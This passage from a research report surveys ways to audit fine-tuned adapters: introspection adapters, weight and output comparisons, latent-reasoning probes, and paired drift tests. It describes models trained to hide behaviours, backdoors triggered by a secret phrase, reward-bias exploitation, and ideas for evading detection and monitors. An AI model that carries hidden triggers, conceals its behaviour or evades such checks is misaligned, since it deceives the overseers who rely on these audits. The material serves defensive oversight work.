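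An overseer most needs to recover a skill's arbitrary details. Any competent writer would guess that an adapter for monthly reports totals sales by region, but not that it flags changes above 10 per cent rather than 15. A plausible recovered document is therefore weak evidence about the adapter unless the same recovery method produces a different document from the wrong adapter.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

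Instead of recovering a whole document, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to answer a question about how their weights had changed. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many copies of one model, each of which the researchers have altered in a known way. It then trains a single new adapter A to minimise

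L(A) = average of −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

Here Mᵢ is an altered copy, qᵢ is a question about the alteration and yᵢ is the right answer. Only the adapter A changes during training. Because it has to work on every copy, it can't just memorise one answer.

In the main test, each alteration made the model mention a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained A on 4,660 altered copies and tested it on another 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" With A mounted, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the prompts didn't include the codes. The same question scored 1.21 without A, and guessing from the models' replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible space, a trigger absent from A's training.

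Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned. It worked well, but an adapter trained on either kind of change to a model was almost useless on the other.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, therefore trained on a wider range of changes, using about 600 altered copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The copies' behaviours included odd habits, secret triggers and harmful roles. A second stage of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An investigating agent found the behaviour in 59 per cent of attempts with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next best tool. An attempt counted as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a successful attempt could still include nine wrong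 guesses.

The reports were less complete when the changes were unfamiliar. One model had learned 52 ways to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. Its reports described 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never included the aim of raising its score. Other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. At least one report identified the missing refusals in seven of these nine models, but no report mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues also warn of many false positives. When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, its report tends to describe one of them anyway.

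In a later study, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) examined changes that nobody had intended. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned and published, mostly for ordinary purposes, and compared each with its original on 1,523 safety prompts. They then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer or riskier in 13 categories. The reports remained useful for models and categories that were not in the training data. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using them as a lightweight first check before full safety tests.

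These adapters produce descriptions of a topic, a habit or a shift in safety, whereas a skill is a sequence of steps with conditions. By mounting one alongside its monthly-report adapter, the firm might learn that the model now prepares sales reports, but probably not how the model treats refunds.

### Examining the weights and the outputs

An overseer who only wants to know whether an adapter does something it shouldn't may not need a translation. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested this on 96 adapters for a small model that writes code. Half had a planted fault. If the prompt contained a secret phrase, the model's code sent its web requests to a different address, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

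The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, received six example tasks, a page of evidence, and a brief on what the training was supposed to change. It estimated the probability of a security-relevant change that the brief didn't cover. An estimate above 50 per cent counted as a flag.

In one condition, the page listed the words that the change in weights affected most, which a script calculated without running any text through the model. In the other, a script ran the six tasks, with correct answers already filled in, through both the original and the adapted model, and the page listed the words that the adapter had made at least twice as likely at each point.

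| Page of evidence | Faulty adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weights | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The tasks never contained the secret phrase, so the fault must have raised the probability of the wrong address a little even without it.

Bulut warns that the zero applies to one summary page and two kinds of adapter. These adapters changed only the model's attention weights, so half of the page was empty, because it analyses a different part of the last layer. When training had changed the weights in every layer, the reviewer used the same kind of page and flagged 40 of 47 faulty models and 7 of 320 clean ones. LatentSkill's adapters also change the part covered by the empty half, so the page might work better on them, but Bulut did not test any.

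The 41 detections are limited evidence too. The model had only 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and all the faulty adapters redirected requests in the same way. No attacker tried to evade the test, but a real attacker might train the adapter until the fault had no effect without the secret phrase. The test raised one false alarm among only 48 clean adapters, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10 per cent.

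The reviewer's verdict depended on the brief. In the tests on fully retrained models, the reviewer flagged only 1 of 47 faulty models when the brief allowed the redirect. The firm could therefore use SKILL.md as the brief and ask a reviewer whether the adapter does anything that the document doesn't mention.

Swadha and colleagues also found that the pointless inventory habit was easier to detect by running the adapter than by examining its weights alone. In the weights, the word "inventory" stood out just as much in an adapter without the habit. When they compared the models' internal activity during games, the word ranked first only for the adapter with the habit. However, they chose which layer to report after seeing the results, so the finding about internal activity needs a fresh test.

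### Monitoring a model that reasons without text

An overseer can also monitor the model's internal activity while it works. This matters most when the agent writes down neither its skill nor its reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared small models that wrote out their reasoning with others that reasoned in internal numbers. Some prompts included a hint, such as a user's remark about what the answer might be. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to detect whether the hint had changed the answer.

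The most reliable monitor overall was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it gave its answer. In mathematics, written reasoning was about as informative as the probe. When the hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the model's last calculation in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. Written reasoning helped much less with common-sense questions, where a model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer. The researchers conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

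Translating the internal numbers into words had mixed results. In mathematics, the translations often included numbers from the calculation, and monitors reading these translations did about as well as those reading written reasoning. On common-sense questions, one translator produced a phrase beginning with "People" for every step.

The probes also did worse on unfamiliar questions. A probe's score is how often it ranked a case where the hint had changed the answer above one where it hadn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a new set of common-sense questions, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for one kind of latent reasoning and from 0.78 to 0.53 for another, but only from 0.81 to 0.76 for written reasoning. In mathematics, no probe's score fell by more than 0.05.

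Ferreira and colleagues used one model with a billion parameters, one kind of hint, and extra training that made the models rely on hints. A firm could build a similar probe to detect whether its agent had applied the refund rule, but the firm would need many examples for which it already knew the answer. The probe wouldn't detect faults it hadn't been trained to find.

### When the source skill no longer matches

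If the source skill is kept, the latent version doesn't have to be translated back into text. Skill-Pro proposes keeping readable versions of mature skills, and text files take up almost no space. A reviewer can then read every instruction without the omissions or inventions of a recovered document.

But the file describes what the operator converted, and the agent may have changed since. Suppose the firm makes its adapter in January and trains it further in June on recent reports. As could happen with soft tokens, the adapter learns the staff's threshold of 8 per cent, while SKILL.md still lists 10 and has an empty version history. An auditor who reads the file will approve a rule that the agent no longer follows. This could be worse than having no file, because an auditor with nothing to read would at least know to test the adapter.

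The text and the adapter can also stop matching if someone edits the text without making a new adapter, or merges the adapter with another. Yoshida and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests or more inclined to agree with users. SKILL.md doesn't mention refusals or agreement with users, so every line in it could still be accurate after such a change.

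Two simple checks catch some of these problems. The firm can store cryptographic hashes of the text, the adapter and the base model to detect changes, though a different hash wouldn't show whether the change affected the reports. It can also compare the words that the adapter's weights point towards with the words in the document. Swadha and colleagues found that 73 per cent of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own source document, compared with 11 per cent in other documents. This comparison would reveal an adapter stored under the wrong name, but not a threshold that had changed from 10 to 8.

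### A paired test for changed behaviour

To detect the changed threshold, the firm has to compare how the agent behaves with the text and with the adapter. It would run each test case twice on the same base model, once with SKILL.md in the prompt and no adapter, and once with the adapter and no SKILL.md. It would then compare the totals and the changes the agent points out, ignoring differences in wording.

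Old spreadsheets are good ordinary cases because the firm knows the correct totals. They may still miss the problem. If sales in every region changed by less than 8 per cent or more than 10, both versions would produce the same report. The firm therefore also needs unusual cases, at least one for each rule:

| Test case | What it checks | Result that SKILL.md calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in one region rise by 9 per cent | The threshold | The report doesn't point out the change |
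| Refunds appear as "returns" | The refund rule | The totals exclude them |
| A region has no sales this month | A missing value | The report points out the fall |
| A user asks which products customers returned most | The skill's limits | The agent keeps the refunds and answers the question |

Each case needs several runs. The adapter may never have matched the text exactly, so the firm should run the whole test when it first makes the adapter and save the results. Afterwards, it can calculate

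drift = disagreement now − disagreement when the adapter was new

If the two versions disagreed in 2 of 50 paired runs in January and 3 of 50 in July, the difference could easily be chance. If they instead disagreed in 15 of 50 in July, the firm should find out which cases changed. It could then make a new adapter from SKILL.md, or update SKILL.md if it preferred the new behaviour. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the text, the adapter, the base model or the harness.

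The experiments with pointless habits suggest that such comparisons can work. When Swadha and colleagues gave the agent an automatically generated list of the points where the original and adapted models first diverged, it identified the inventory habit in all six sessions. The habit was easy to find, because the adapted model showed it in 87 per cent of games.

Rare changes are harder to find. Even if the two versions agree on 60 ordinary spreadsheets, they could still differ on about 5 per cent of similar ones. The firm could make each case more sensitive with Bulut's comparison of outputs. It would give both versions the same finished report, and a script would list the words to which one version assigned a much higher probability than the other did. This might reveal a shift in the threshold before it changed any report, although Bulut tested the method only on planted faults. All the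 firm's cases could still miss a behaviour that depends on a secret phrase.

### Access, cost and remaining errors

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing Writer | The adapter and its base model | Training on thousands of skills, then less than two minutes per document | Missing and invented instructions, and almost no recovery from answer-based adapters |
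| Introspection adapter | The altered model's weights | Training on hundreds of altered models, then cheap to use | Invented behaviours and incomplete reports |
| Summary of the weights | Both sets of weights | Clean models for comparison, then about 12 seconds per review | Missed every faulty adapter in Bulut's test |
| Comparison of outputs | Word probabilities from both models | Clean models for comparison, then 12 short runs and a review | Faults that have no effect on the example tasks |
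| Source skill with paired tests | The source text, and permission to run both versions | Repeated runs, and someone to design the unusual cases | Behaviour that no test case brings out |

A client who receives only the finished report doesn't have enough access to use any of these methods. An outside auditor could do the paired test without seeing any weights if the firm supplied SKILL.md and ran the auditor's spreadsheets through both versions. The paired test is probably the best choice for the firm, which already has the source skill and old spreadsheets with known totals. The firm can then use the other methods to look for behaviour that the source skill doesn't mention.

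Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems.

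Someone who downloads a stranger's adapter is in a weaker position than the firm. If its maker trained it only on answers and withheld the source skill, the user has no document for a paired test, and the Executing Writer would recover almost nothing. The user can still have an agent compare the model's outputs with and without the adapter. If the agent writes a convincing skill from the differences, the user should have another agent do the same with an unrelated adapter, to find out how much of the document was guesswork.
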